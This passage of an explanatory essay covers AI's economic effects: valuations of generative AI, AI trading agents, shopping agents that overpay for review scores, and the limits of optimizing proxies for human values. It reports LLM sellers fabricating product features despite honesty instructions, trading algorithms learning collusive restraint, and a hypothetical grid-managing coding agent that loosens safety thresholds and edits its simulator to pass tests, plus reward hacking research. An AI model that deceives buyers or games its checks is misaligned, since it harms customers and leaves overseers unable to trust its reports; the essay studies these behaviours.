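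Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the method to generative AI in 2025. American users wanted an average of $98 to give it up for a month, which comes to $97 billion a year for about 82 million users. By comparison, the generative AI products of four leading companies brought in about $7 billion in US revenue in 2024. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual value to American consumers at $172 billion by early 2026.

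### Objections to the estimates

Comparing $97 billion with $7 billion exaggerates how unusual AI is. Revenue measures only what people pay, and even a good that isn't free can be worth far more to them than that, as in the earlier water example. Free goods differ from paid ones because GDP leaves them out even when they improve or spread.

The results also depend on whether researchers ask what people would pay for a service or what they would accept to give it up. In Sunstein's survey, the median Facebook user wanted about 20 times as much to give up the site as the median user would pay for it. If the same ratio held for generative AI, the $97 billion would shrink to about $5 billion. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, but the gap leaves the size of the benefit very uncertain.

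Researchers also cannot simply add up the values of different services. The median values for the eight categories in the 2019 study total about $32,000 a year, more than half the median American household's income in 2017, but participants considered giving up one service at a time, with all the others still available. Email would be worth more to someone who had already lost messaging apps, and online maps might be worth less to someone who no longer had a search engine to find places to go.

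The most serious objection is that people may value a service partly because others use it, as Bursztyn and colleagues found with TikTok. This could also happen with AI in job applications. In the example with the $12 job, a freelancer who lost the writing tool while everyone else kept it would earn at most $10 after costs, instead of $10.90. Each freelancer would want 90 cents to give it up, so a choice experiment would measure a benefit of 90 cents per user. Compared with a market in which nobody has the tool, the less able freelancers gain 90 cents but the able ones lose 10 cents, so the average gain is only 40 cents. It would be smaller still if employers made worse hires.

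## AI systems as traders, shoppers and sellers

Some people now let software make market decisions for them, whereas a freelancer who uses a chatbot to write a proposal still decides which jobs to apply for. In May 2026 the American brokerage Robinhood announced that customers could let their own AI agents trade on their accounts (Galanis 2026, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*). Other agents book hotels or write product listings. Prices and ratings then depend partly on what information these agents have, which options they tend to choose, and how easily they can be misled.

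### What prices reveal when traders use AI

Suppose one investor visits a supplier and learns that a company's orders are unexpectedly strong, while another uses AI to find a pattern in the company's published reports. Both trades move the share price, but only the first is based on a fact that was not already public. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) presents a model in which better AI makes prices reflect more analysis of public records but fewer new facts.

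This happens because investors who can already predict a company's sales from public records learn less from the supplier's news, so they trade less on it. In the model, the amount an investor trades per unit of private news is

response = β/(γv)

Here β is how far the news moves the investor's forecast, v is the remaining uncertainty about the payoff, and γ measures risk aversion. Better AI lowers β, which makes the trade smaller, but it also lowers v, which makes the investor trade more aggressively.

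Suppose a company's sales have a variance of 1 given the public records. The error in the supplier's news also has a variance of 1, and unrelated influences on the payoff add another 1. Then β is 0.5 and v is 1.5. If better AI halves the uncertainty about sales, β falls to 0.33 and v to 1.33, so the investor trades 25 percent less on the same news. Shimao proves that the trade always shrinks if the private news concerns the same thing that drives the payoff. If AI also removes other risks, investors may trade more on their news.

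Smaller trades on private news are harder to distinguish from random buying and selling. In one of Shimao's simulated markets, the spread of advanced AI reduced how much someone could learn from the price by about 13 percent if they had already done the advanced analysis. Someone who could do only simple analysis learned about 36 percent more from the price, because it now reflected conclusions they could not have reached alone. The changes were smaller in markets of trained neural networks, where the improvement in forecasts from seeing the price fell by 6.8 percent for the first group and rose by 12.4 percent for the second.

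Investors who never buy the new AI add to the loss of new facts, because they refit their forecasts to prices changed by other people's AI and then rely less on their own news. The reward for upgrading also shrinks as AI spreads, by 44 percent in the neural-network markets, because the price already contains much of the analysis. Traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model had the same reason not to pay for research.

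Shimao tested part of this on real data by forecasting American companies' quarterly earnings across 58,807 firm-quarters (one company in one quarter). A simple model and a richer one made forecasts from public data, then again with the current share price, the company's market value and its latest monthly return added. These additions reduced the simple model's squared error by 0.60 percent and the richer model's by 0.14 percent.

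This supports the claim that prices help weaker forecasters more, although both gains are tiny. The test compares two readers of the same prices, not markets with and without AI, so it is not evidence that AI has changed prices.

### The record of earlier algorithms

Earlier trading software seems mostly to have improved prices. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) cites research by Terrence Hendershott and colleagues, who found that algorithmic trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices and made price quotes more informative. Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, who use very fast computers, tend to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary pricing errors. But in the Flash Crash of May 2010, high-frequency traders amplified a sudden fall in prices that they had not started.

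Galanis cites further work on both sides. Jérôme Dugast and Thierry Foucault showed in 2025 that abundant data makes prices more informative, while Brian Weller showed in 2018 that algorithmic trading can discourage investors from gathering information.

These findings are compatible if algorithms get known facts into prices faster but reduce the reward for discovering new ones. Shimao's model leads to a similar conclusion through a different mechanism, in which investors still have private news but trade less on it. Most of the favorable evidence predates language models, so it is a weak guide to what AI agents will do.

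### AI agents in a prediction market

A market can combine scattered information only if traders learn from one another's trades. Galanis tested whether AI agents can do this. In each market, three agents received private signals that together settled a yes-or-no question, then traded a $1 contract on the answer. In the easiest of four versions, a trader had to work out only one other trader's signal. The hardest resembled the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which players see every face except their own and must infer whether theirs is dirty from what the others do. In theory, rational traders bring the price to the contract's correct value in all four versions.

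Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight language models in January 2026. The median price of the correct answer was almost $1 in the two easier versions, 73 cents in the hard version and 50 cents in the hardest, which is no better than a coin toss. People have a similar limit, since most manage no more than two steps of the kind of reasoning these markets require. Lionel Page and Christoph Siemroth found that prices in 664 experimental markets with human traders reflected less than half of the traders' private information.

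In April, Galanis repeated the test with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models found the truth more often in the three easier versions but not in the hardest. Prices in the hardest version tended to stay near 50 cents instead of moving strongly toward the wrong answer, which is still an improvement because a price of 50 cents favors neither answer.

### Trading algorithms that hold back

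Traders who know what an asset is worth can earn more as a group if each trades less, because large orders push the price towards the asset's value and leave less profit. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated such traders in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. The traders used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which an algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each action earns. The algorithms could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to trade less and earned more than they would have by competing.

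*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives figures for a similar market with two informed traders. For each dollar by which the asset's value differs from its average, each trader orders 0.71 units when they compete and 0.53 when they form a cartel, which raises their profits by one eighth. By these figures, the price would account for 67 percent of the variation in value under competition and 53 percent under the cartel.

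Dou and colleagues found two reasons for the restraint. One applies when there is little random trading and many investors ignore news about value. The algorithms can then tell from the last price whether someone traded too aggressively. A large price move sets off a spell of aggressive trading that hurts everyone, so holding back is more profitable.

If prices are too noisy for this, the algorithms still avoid aggressive trading, but because of a learning error. Aggressive orders have more variable results. After bad luck, an algorithm stops placing them, so it never corrects its low estimate of how well they do. After good luck, it keeps placing them, and later results bring its estimate back down. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the earlier one "artificial intelligence".

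Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, which these algorithms lack. The objection matters for competition law, but prices are less informative whatever the behavior is called. The remedy depends on which mechanism causes the behavior.

Tran and Yu tested this by copying a running market and forcing one algorithm in the copy to trade harder for one period. Its rival didn't react, and the extra trading raised the first algorithm's profit by 23 percent of what a competing trader earns in a period. The restraint therefore came from the learning error, and it disappeared when the algorithms also updated their estimates for actions they had not taken. In a different game, where firms set prices for products, Q-learning algorithms did punish a rival that undercut them.

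A trading firm could therefore profit by using a better algorithm, and competition might solve the problem. Dou and colleagues think firms will avoid upgrading because their rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. But each firm would gain by upgrading first.

Tran and Yu's market has no investors who ignore news, so their result does not rule out punishment in markets where such investors are common. It also does not show that language models will behave like Q-learning algorithms. When they gave GPT-5.5 the same trading task, it traded about as aggressively as a competing trader should.

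Learning algorithms can also push a price too high. In *The Invisible Handshake*, Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2025) model one algorithm that sets how far each trade moves the price and another that decides how much to trade. Both hold the asset and value their holdings at the latest price, so both appear richer when it rises. The researchers prove that the two algorithms can learn to let purchases raise the price more than sales lower it. If purchases and sales are equally likely, and each purchase raises the price by 1 percent while each sale lowers it by 0.5 percent, the price will typically be 28 percent too high after 100 trades. The model rules out short selling, which might otherwise bring the price back down.

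### AI shoppers and review scores

When a user asks an AI agent to book a Manhattan hotel for under $400 a night, many hotels qualify, so the agent's own preferences determine which one the user gets. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) measured these preferences by having 28 language models choose among real New York hotels in 3,600 choices, each shown with the options in two different orders. Prices varied randomly within each hotel's usual range, so the choices showed how much more a model would pay for a better review score.

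Five small models picked whichever hotel came first at least 88 percent of the time. Among the 20 models with clear preferences, the median model valued one more point on a ten-point review scale at $269 a night, for a room costing about $250. The figures ranged from $68 for Gemma2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini. Kireyev also collected estimates for people, most of which lie between zero and $61 a point. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict how much they would pay for quality.

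Suppose a traveler values each point of a hotel's score at $20 and must choose between a $250 hotel with a score of 8.0 and a $350 hotel with a score of 8.6. The 0.6-point difference is worth $12 to the traveler, but the median model weighs it as if it were worth $161, so the model books the more expensive hotel and the traveler pays an extra $100.

The dollar figures are rough. Asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering cut its valuation from $1,020 to $147, and giving Gemma2 9B a persona raised its valuation from $70 to $215. The human figures come from studies that used other methods, such as measuring how hotels' posted prices vary with their review scores, and Kireyev did not ask people to make the same choices as the models. The models probably overvalue review scores, but how much is uncertain.

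If AI shopping agents give ratings more weight than people do, faking ratings becomes more profitable. Suppose bought reviews raise a hotel's score by 0.2 points. The hotel can then charge about $12 more a night to guests who value a point at $61, but about $54 more to the median model's users. Over 1,000 nights, the fake reviews bring in $54,000 instead of $12,000 and cost no more to buy. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, these higher stakes could make ratings less reliable for everyone.

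### What a sentence is worth to a seller

Sellers can influence agents without changing the ratings. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to choose between two closely matched products, one of which had a sentence added to its description. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more GPT-4o would pay for headphones when each sentence was added to their description.

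| Sentence in the description | Price premium |
|---|---|
| "A popular choice." | 0.7% |
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | 1.3% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | 22.3% |

The 12.9 percent premium comes to about $17 on a $130 pair. Part of it may be reasonable, because a product that 10,000 people chose may well be good, but the model had no way to check the claim. The 22.3 percent premium is harder to defend, since the two sentences state the same fact.

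Counting only how often a model picks a product would have missed these differences. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with "only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time, but it would pay almost nothing extra for it.

The 13 percent figure comes from GPT-4o, an old model, and is not an average for AI shoppers. Rewording the task changed the premiums for the strongest sentences by up to about 8 percentage points. For the same best-seller claim, Claude Sonnet would pay only 1.8 percent more and Llama-3.3-70B 13.4 percent more. Nova Micro kept choosing the product with that claim at more than twice the price, but it barely reacted to prices in general.

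A seller can add a sentence for free and test many versions on a model before publishing one. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine sentences this way. When they retested the best one, its premium was 13 percentage points above the average for the nine. A trick that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, whereas human shoppers vary more. But a developer can also fix the weakness for all of a model's users at once.

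### Reputation penalties for AI merchants

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as sellers in a simulated marketplace based on real product catalogs. The models saw some of a product's true features and their rivals' listings, then wrote their own listings. The researchers counted an added feature as fabricated if the catalog did not support it. Under competitive pressure, the models' fabrication rates were 63 to 80 percent, even when they were instructed to be honest. Other language models, acting as buyers, preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80 percent of the time.

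A real platform usually cannot check every claim, so Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses only complaints. After each round, a merchant's reputation falls by

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the complaint rate, r is the merchant's current reputation on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. The threshold τ protects honest merchants. In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied customers complained by mistake and τ was 7.5 percent, so a merchant with only mistaken complaints normally lost nothing. With λ at 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation lost 4.6 times as much for the same excess complaints as one with no reputation. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers question a trusted merchant's claims less often, so each complaint is a sign of more deception.

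Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91 percent under a flat penalty without a threshold. Dishonest merchants sold less as their reputations fell, which protected buyers even from merchants that kept lying.

The penalty alone barely made the merchants more honest. Yang and colleagues therefore added a short note whenever a merchant's score fell, in which they asked the model to reconsider what might have lowered its reputation and sales. The note did not mention honesty. When the models also kept the lesson in memory, the penalty and the note cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic note at the same moments had almost no effect. Without the memory, merchants went back to lying once their scores recovered.

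Telling the models in every round that lying would hurt their reputation and sales worked less well. They often repeated this reasoning, but their fabrication rate stayed near 50 percent.

Honesty improved only when the penalty came with a reminder, which a real merchant might leave out. In the simulation, misled buyers are equally likely to complain about any false claim. Real customers soon discover that a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but they may never learn that "organic" jam isn't organic. A penalty based on complaints could therefore push merchants towards lies that buyers can't check.

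### When AI agents choose for people

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks when the first welfare theorem still holds if AI agents make people's choices. Perrier proves a version of the theorem whose conditions include the following:

- An agent chooses what is best for its user, or the economy has some way to correct the difference, such as liability or audits.
- Nobody manipulates people's beliefs or preferences without paying for it or facing regulation.
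- Buyers can verify what they are getting.

The agent that overpays for review scores violates the first condition, and the merchant that invents features violates the last. According to Perrier, a user with a badly chosen agent loses at most the amount by which the agent overrates its choice compared with the user's best option. In the hotel example, the agent overrates the more expensive hotel by $149, and the traveler loses $88.

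As with the original theorem, an economy could meet all the conditions even if most people could afford almost nothing.

### When people have little to spend

Companies make what people want largely because people have money, and most people have money because employers need their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could break this link. If AI does most work more cheaply than people, wages make up less of total income, so companies gain less by serving people who live on wages and more by serving other companies, governments and the owners of AI. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, because each company only has to keep selling to whoever can pay.

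Prices would then reflect ordinary people's needs less and less, for the same reason that the banker outbid the cleaner for the specialist's appointment. Suppose someone who earns $50,000 a year would pay $100 to avoid a power cut. With logarithmic utility, the same person would pay only about $10 on an income of $5,000, although the power cut would be just as unpleasant. A data center that offered $50 for the electricity would now outbid them. The price would still measure willingness to pay correctly, but it would be a poor proxy for need, even if it was a fairly good one when most people earned a decent wage.

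The income from AI goes to people, because people own AI systems and the companies that run them. The data center's owners bid for electricity because they expect to profit. But how this income is divided depends on which people own the companies. Suppose wages are 60 percent of all income, and the richest tenth of the population earns 30 percent of wages and owns 80 percent of capital. The other nine tenths then receive half of all income. If wages fall to 10 percent of income and nothing else changes, their share drops to a quarter.

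They could still be better off. If total income also quadrupled, their quarter would be worth twice as much as their half was before. They could buy more of whatever AI makes cheap, but richer people would outbid them more often for land and other things in fixed supply.

Governments could also tax the profits from AI and pay everyone an income, or hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Either would give people money to spend whether or not anyone needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments would have less reason to do this, because a state that gets its revenue from a few AI companies can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their work and taxes. Norway saves its oil revenue in a public fund and remains a democracy, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, which suggests that such arrangements are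 easier to set up while citizens still have bargaining power.

A third reply relies on law. AI systems generally cannot own property in their own names, and legislators could keep it that way. They could also guarantee some things regardless of income, such as a minimum supply of electricity, which would protect people whose bids no longer have much influence. A ban on AI ownership would do less, because it would not spread wealth more evenly, and an owner who approves whatever the software recommends has little control. Laws also need political support, so the worry about redistribution applies here too.

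The argument matters most if AI replaces nearly all paid work. If some essential tasks still require people, their wages could rise as AI makes everything else cheaper, and companies would have good reason to keep selling them what they want.

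## Can prices and scores represent human values to an AI?

Nobody has written down everything people care about in a form that a machine could follow. Prices and ratings already summarize billions of human decisions, so an AI developer might hope to use them instead. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People reveal what they value in what they pay for and praise.
2. Prices and scores combine this information without serious loss.
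3. The result still tracks value when a capable system maximizes it.
4. So a system that maximizes the result serves human values.

Developers already train chatbots in a similar way. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy for what people want.

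### What choices reveal

Choices have some advantages over statements as evidence of what people value. Someone who spends $30 on a concert gives up whatever else the money would have bought, while telling a survey that one loves classical music requires no such sacrifice. People can also choose between two apartments without being able to explain what makes one better. A developer who learns from choices also doesn't have to decide which values are correct.

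*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Some researchers now also replace human annotators with AI models, so the resulting scores no longer directly record what any person praised.

But choices reflect many things besides values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people who put career before relationships. They may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and the choice looks the same either way. Correcting choices for addiction or ignorance doesn't solve this problem, because the analyst still has to decide what people really want, as with the value of Facebook.

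Mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a father loses to his daughter at chess every evening. He may be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants her to win. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, who showed that behavior alone does not reveal the preferences of people who sometimes act irrationally.

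Anyone who knew the father could probably tell which it was. People make such inferences all the time from what they know about one another, and an AI trained on human writing might do the same. Choices are therefore good evidence of values for an observer who already understands people fairly well. This claim is weaker than the first premise, because such an observer needs much more than prices and scores.

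### Combining choices into one number

Averaging many ratings removes most of the random error, and prices condense facts scattered among many people, as Hayek argued. Unequal incomes distort prices, and the distortion could grow if the owners of AI systems came to do most of the buying. But an analyst can at least reweight bids by income.

Averaging ratings doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that human feedback often has such a bias, for example because people flatter.

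Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 of 100 users slightly prefer short answers and gain 1 point of value from them, while the other 40 need detailed answers and gain 3 points from them. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns that short answers win 60 percent of the time, so it scores them higher. A chatbot that maximizes this score gives everyone short answers, which produces 60 points. Detailed answers for everyone would have produced 120, and asking each user which kind they wanted, then providing it, would have produced 180.

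More information disappears when one organization passes its measure on to another. In Edelman and colleagues' example, a social media user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a count of daily active users, then advertising views, then quarterly revenue. An investor who sees only the revenue can't tell whether users talked to their friends or scrolled for hours.

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that a single scale can't represent some choices, even for one person. In an interview with Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares chocolate pudding with strawberry ice cream. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. A common test is to improve the pudding slightly. If the two desserts had been equal, the improved pudding should now be better than the ice cream, yet many people would still think neither is better. No scores fit this pattern, because if both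 desserts start at 7, the improved pudding gets 7.1 and has to rank above the ice cream. Chang calls such options "on a par", and thinks that many important decisions, such as whether to become a lawyer or a philosopher, are like this.

A system could store a range of scores for each option and leave options unranked when their ranges overlap. But Chang would object to reading the range as uncertainty about a true score, since she does not think hard choices come from missing information.

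These losses matter little for a system that buys olive oil, but they are serious for one that has to weigh many people's interests or advise someone on a career.

### What happens to values that the proxy leaves out

Companies that pursue profit often make good products, and training on human feedback has made chatbots safer and more useful. So maximizing an imperfect proxy can do a lot of good, at least while easy improvements remain.

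*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but gives a system a fixed proxy that counts only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but all of them draw on the same limited resources, so at some point the system can raise one only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum. The system keeps increasing the proxy until it is as high as possible.

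Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles on a final outcome, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it further and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the objective includes.

Suppose the true value is √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of two attributes and must add up to 100, and the proxy counts only a. Because of the square roots, the first units of each attribute add more value than later ones. If the system starts at a = 25, the value is 13.7. As the system raises a, the value climbs to 14.1 at a = 50, falls back to 13.7 at a = 75 and drops to 10 at a = 100. The proxy rises throughout, so an observer who saw only the proxy would miss the fall in value.

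Their main theorem concerns how bad the outcome can get. It assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually becomes impossible or makes the world worse than any given standard. More exactly, for every level of value, the outcomes that reach it within the resource limit must form a closed and bounded set. Optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute will then eventually push value below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. The reverse also holds, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. In the example, the loss stops at 10 because b can't fall below zero.

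The model assumes that the system never needs the omitted attributes to produce what the proxy counts. This may be false if a is a company's output and b is its workers' health. If a can be at most twice b, the system stops at a = 67 and b = 33, where the value is 13.9, slightly better than at the start. This dependence may help explain why profit has been a tolerable proxy for as long as companies have needed healthy workers and paying customers.

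### When the harm is real

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is too weak because it shows only that maximizing the proxy would be disastrous if omitted attributes could fall far enough, and perhaps they can't. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a floor, although a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

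Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that no best possible outcome has every omitted attribute at its minimum. If it holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to a best possible outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any outcome with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. If it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the system had done nothing.

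The example meets both conditions, because every outcome with b = 0 has a value of 10 or less and the starting value was 13.7. If b mattered only a fifth as much, the example would meet only the first condition. The starting value would be 6.7, and the system would raise it to 10, close to the maximum of 10.2. So leaving an attribute out of the proxy does little harm if that attribute matters little, or if the world started with too little of the attribute that the proxy counts.

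Neth also defines the loss from using a proxy. In the original example, maximizing a produces 4.1 less value than the best outcome, so it would be worth giving up as much as 4.1 to measure and pursue true value instead. Compared with doing nothing, the loss is 3.7. Both of Neth's conditions concern where the system ends up, not how soon the harm begins.

### Small errors and wrong weights

A proxy can also fail when it includes every attribute but trades them off at the wrong rate. Cross and colleagues study this case. The table applies it to the example, assuming a system that maximizes each proxy completely.

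| Proxy | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 25 | 75 | 13.7 |
| √a + √b | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 2√a + √b | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 3√a + √b | 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| a only | 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

Even a proxy that counts both attributes can make things slightly worse if it gives one of them twice its proper weight. An outcome is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues prove that for any efficient outcome, however little people value it, optimizing some proxy that includes every attribute leads there. The worst case therefore depends on which outcomes are efficient. A restaurant's AI whose proxy counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still end up serving as many terrible meals as possible.

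Their other results concern proxies that are right almost everywhere. Suppose an AI controls two railway switches, which allow four outcomes. People rate three of them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, 0. If a proxy matches the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1, an AI that maximizes the proxy will cause the crash. With 20 switches there are more than a million outcomes, and a thousand random checks would almost certainly miss a single bad one. Cross and colleagues prove that when outcomes vary continuously, such a proxy exists for any test that tolerates some error, however small.

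They prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. In the continuous case, the proxy agrees with human values except for a thin spike at the worst possible outcome, and they concede that this is not a natural mistake. Wrong weights seem a more realistic worry, since developers have to choose weights with little to guide them.

### When a weaker system does better

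In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much a designer would have to tell a very capable system to keep it safe. An untrained robot falls over and harms nobody, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world to satisfy it. In their more practical example, a coding agent manages an energy grid and earns rewards for preventing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator to ensure its code still passes.

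Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information a safe objective must contain. In their simplest case, the bound is the information needed to identify one safe outcome, times the number of safe outcomes the system must list in case some turn out to be unattainable. They suggest the total could reach millions or billions of terabytes.

That figure depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe, each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and the system must choose safely 99 percent of the time. Identifying a safe outcome then takes about 6.5 bits, and the bound is 6.5 million bits, or 0.8 megabytes, less than a typical phone photo. The much larger figure comes from assuming that it might take terabytes to specify a single outcome, but a designer can pick out a safe outcome without describing it in full.

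They also assume that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about other outcomes or, in an extended version, nothing about outcomes outside the same cluster. People generalize far better than that, and language models probably do too. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about capable systems in unfamiliar conditions, but weak evidence that safe objectives are unattainable.

A second result, called Goldilocks' Law, is more encouraging. However little information a designer can provide, some proxy and some level of optimization pressure will make the system do better than it would with no information. The result requires only that some behaviors that look equally good at the start are really better than others. Weakly optimizing for the proxy then makes the better behaviors more likely while keeping the system close to behavior known to be harmless. In the earlier example,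 any stopping point between a = 25 and a = 75 is an improvement.

The theorems reach different conclusions mainly because they assume different amounts of optimization pressure and different kinds of error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the attributes the proxy omits compete for resources with the ones it counts, while Cross and colleagues assume only a tiny error in the wrong place. Both assume that the system can reach the outcome that maximizes the proxy. Goldilocks' Law shows that without this assumption, the same flawed proxy may be useful.

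Real AI systems may not fit the assumption either. Developers usually stop training early and then freeze the model. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly maximizing anything when people use it, but they leave open whether it behaves as if it were.

### Experiments with reward models

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller proxy models on its judgments. As they optimized a chatbot's answers more strongly against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell.

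For the simplest method, which picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the gold score closely followed the formula d(α − βd). Here d measures how far the selection moves the chatbot from its usual answers, and α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, picking the best of 16 answers improves the gold score by 0.99, the best of 1,400 by 1.25, and the best of a million by only 1.02.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) confirms the pattern and adds the effect of data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its formula predicts performance from the optimization effort and the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation.

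It is less clear whether more capable systems make the problem worse. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes evidence that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards, getting a higher proxy score and a lower true one than weaker agents. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which compared only two sizes of chatbot, size made little difference, and in another study a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion. These findings can all be right, because a larger model doesn't necessarily search harder for flaws.

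Better reward models help, but one that does well on a test can still be a poor guide for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy on fixed tests from the performance of systems trained on it. A reward model could judge 95 percent of ordinary pairs of answers correctly and still misjudge the strange answers that a system finds during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models that reason before they judge are not necessarily harder to exploit.

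The gold model in these experiments is itself a program, so the experiments can't reveal a value that it also misses. A real case is easier to find in chatbot rankings, where voters much preferred the chatty version of Llama 4 to the one Meta released.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point where a proxy fails before reaching it. Aouad and colleagues' formula predicts that point fairly well in the laboratory, but fitting such a formula requires a gold score, which doesn't exist outside the laboratory. The third premise therefore seems reasonable under moderate pressure but has little support under stronger pressure.

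### Treating the proxy as evidence

An AI system could treat the objective it receives as evidence of what its designer wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this approach in 2017 and called it "inverse reward design". If the system knows that designers often leave out things that are hard to measure, it won't conclude that something is worthless because the objective omits it.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 90 percent chance that b matters as much as a, and a 10 percent chance that b doesn't matter at all. It maximizes expected value by choosing a = 55, which yields 14.1, almost the best possible result. If it thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, it chooses a = 80, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. If it has never considered that b might matter, it chooses a = 100.

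Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI system could also ask its designer about outcomes it is uncertain about and keep learning as it works. This handles omitted values better than a fixed proxy can, but the system needs a correct picture of how people produce the evidence it learns from. If it takes flattery for sincere praise, more feedback will make it more confident in its mistake. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* therefore describes the task as "judging the judges".

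### Limiting how far the system goes

Cross and colleagues favor quantilizers, a design that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of its options instead of taking the best one. Suppose a system has 1,000 plans, and the plan with the highest proxy score would be a disaster. A maximizer always picks it, while a quantilizer picks it 1 percent of the time. But the quantilizer also usually misses the best of the plans whose scores are accurate, and over 100 such decisions its chance of picking at least one disaster is 63 percent.

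Another kind of limit is to forbid the system from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under this limit, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But in the example, a can't rise unless b falls, so the system couldn't do anything. It would also have to recognize every omitted attribute to leave it unchanged.

Neth considers stopping the system when things get worse. People don't have to measure value exactly to do this, but they have to notice whether it is rising or falling, know whether the system is the cause, and be able to switch the system off. Harm may also appear late. If people in the example noticed the decline only at a = 80, they would already be slightly worse off than at the start.

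Maier and colleagues want a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI that doesn't depend on detecting when a measure stops tracking value. Their argument supports having a limit more than it helps set one, because a limit low enough to be safe in every case could also rule out most of the benefits. A developer who limits optimization may also lose customers to one who doesn't, like the bank that deliberately underuses credit data.

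### Updating the proxy and filling its gaps

Designers can also change the proxy as conditions change. At the start of the example, one more unit of a adds about 0.10 to the value and one more unit of b adds about 0.06, so it makes sense to reward a. These gains are equal at a = 50, where the designers should stop rewarding a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated updates like this keep increasing the value if the system moves slowly and doesn't waste resources. If the system also leaves attributes outside the proxy unchanged at each step, it eventually reaches the best outcome.

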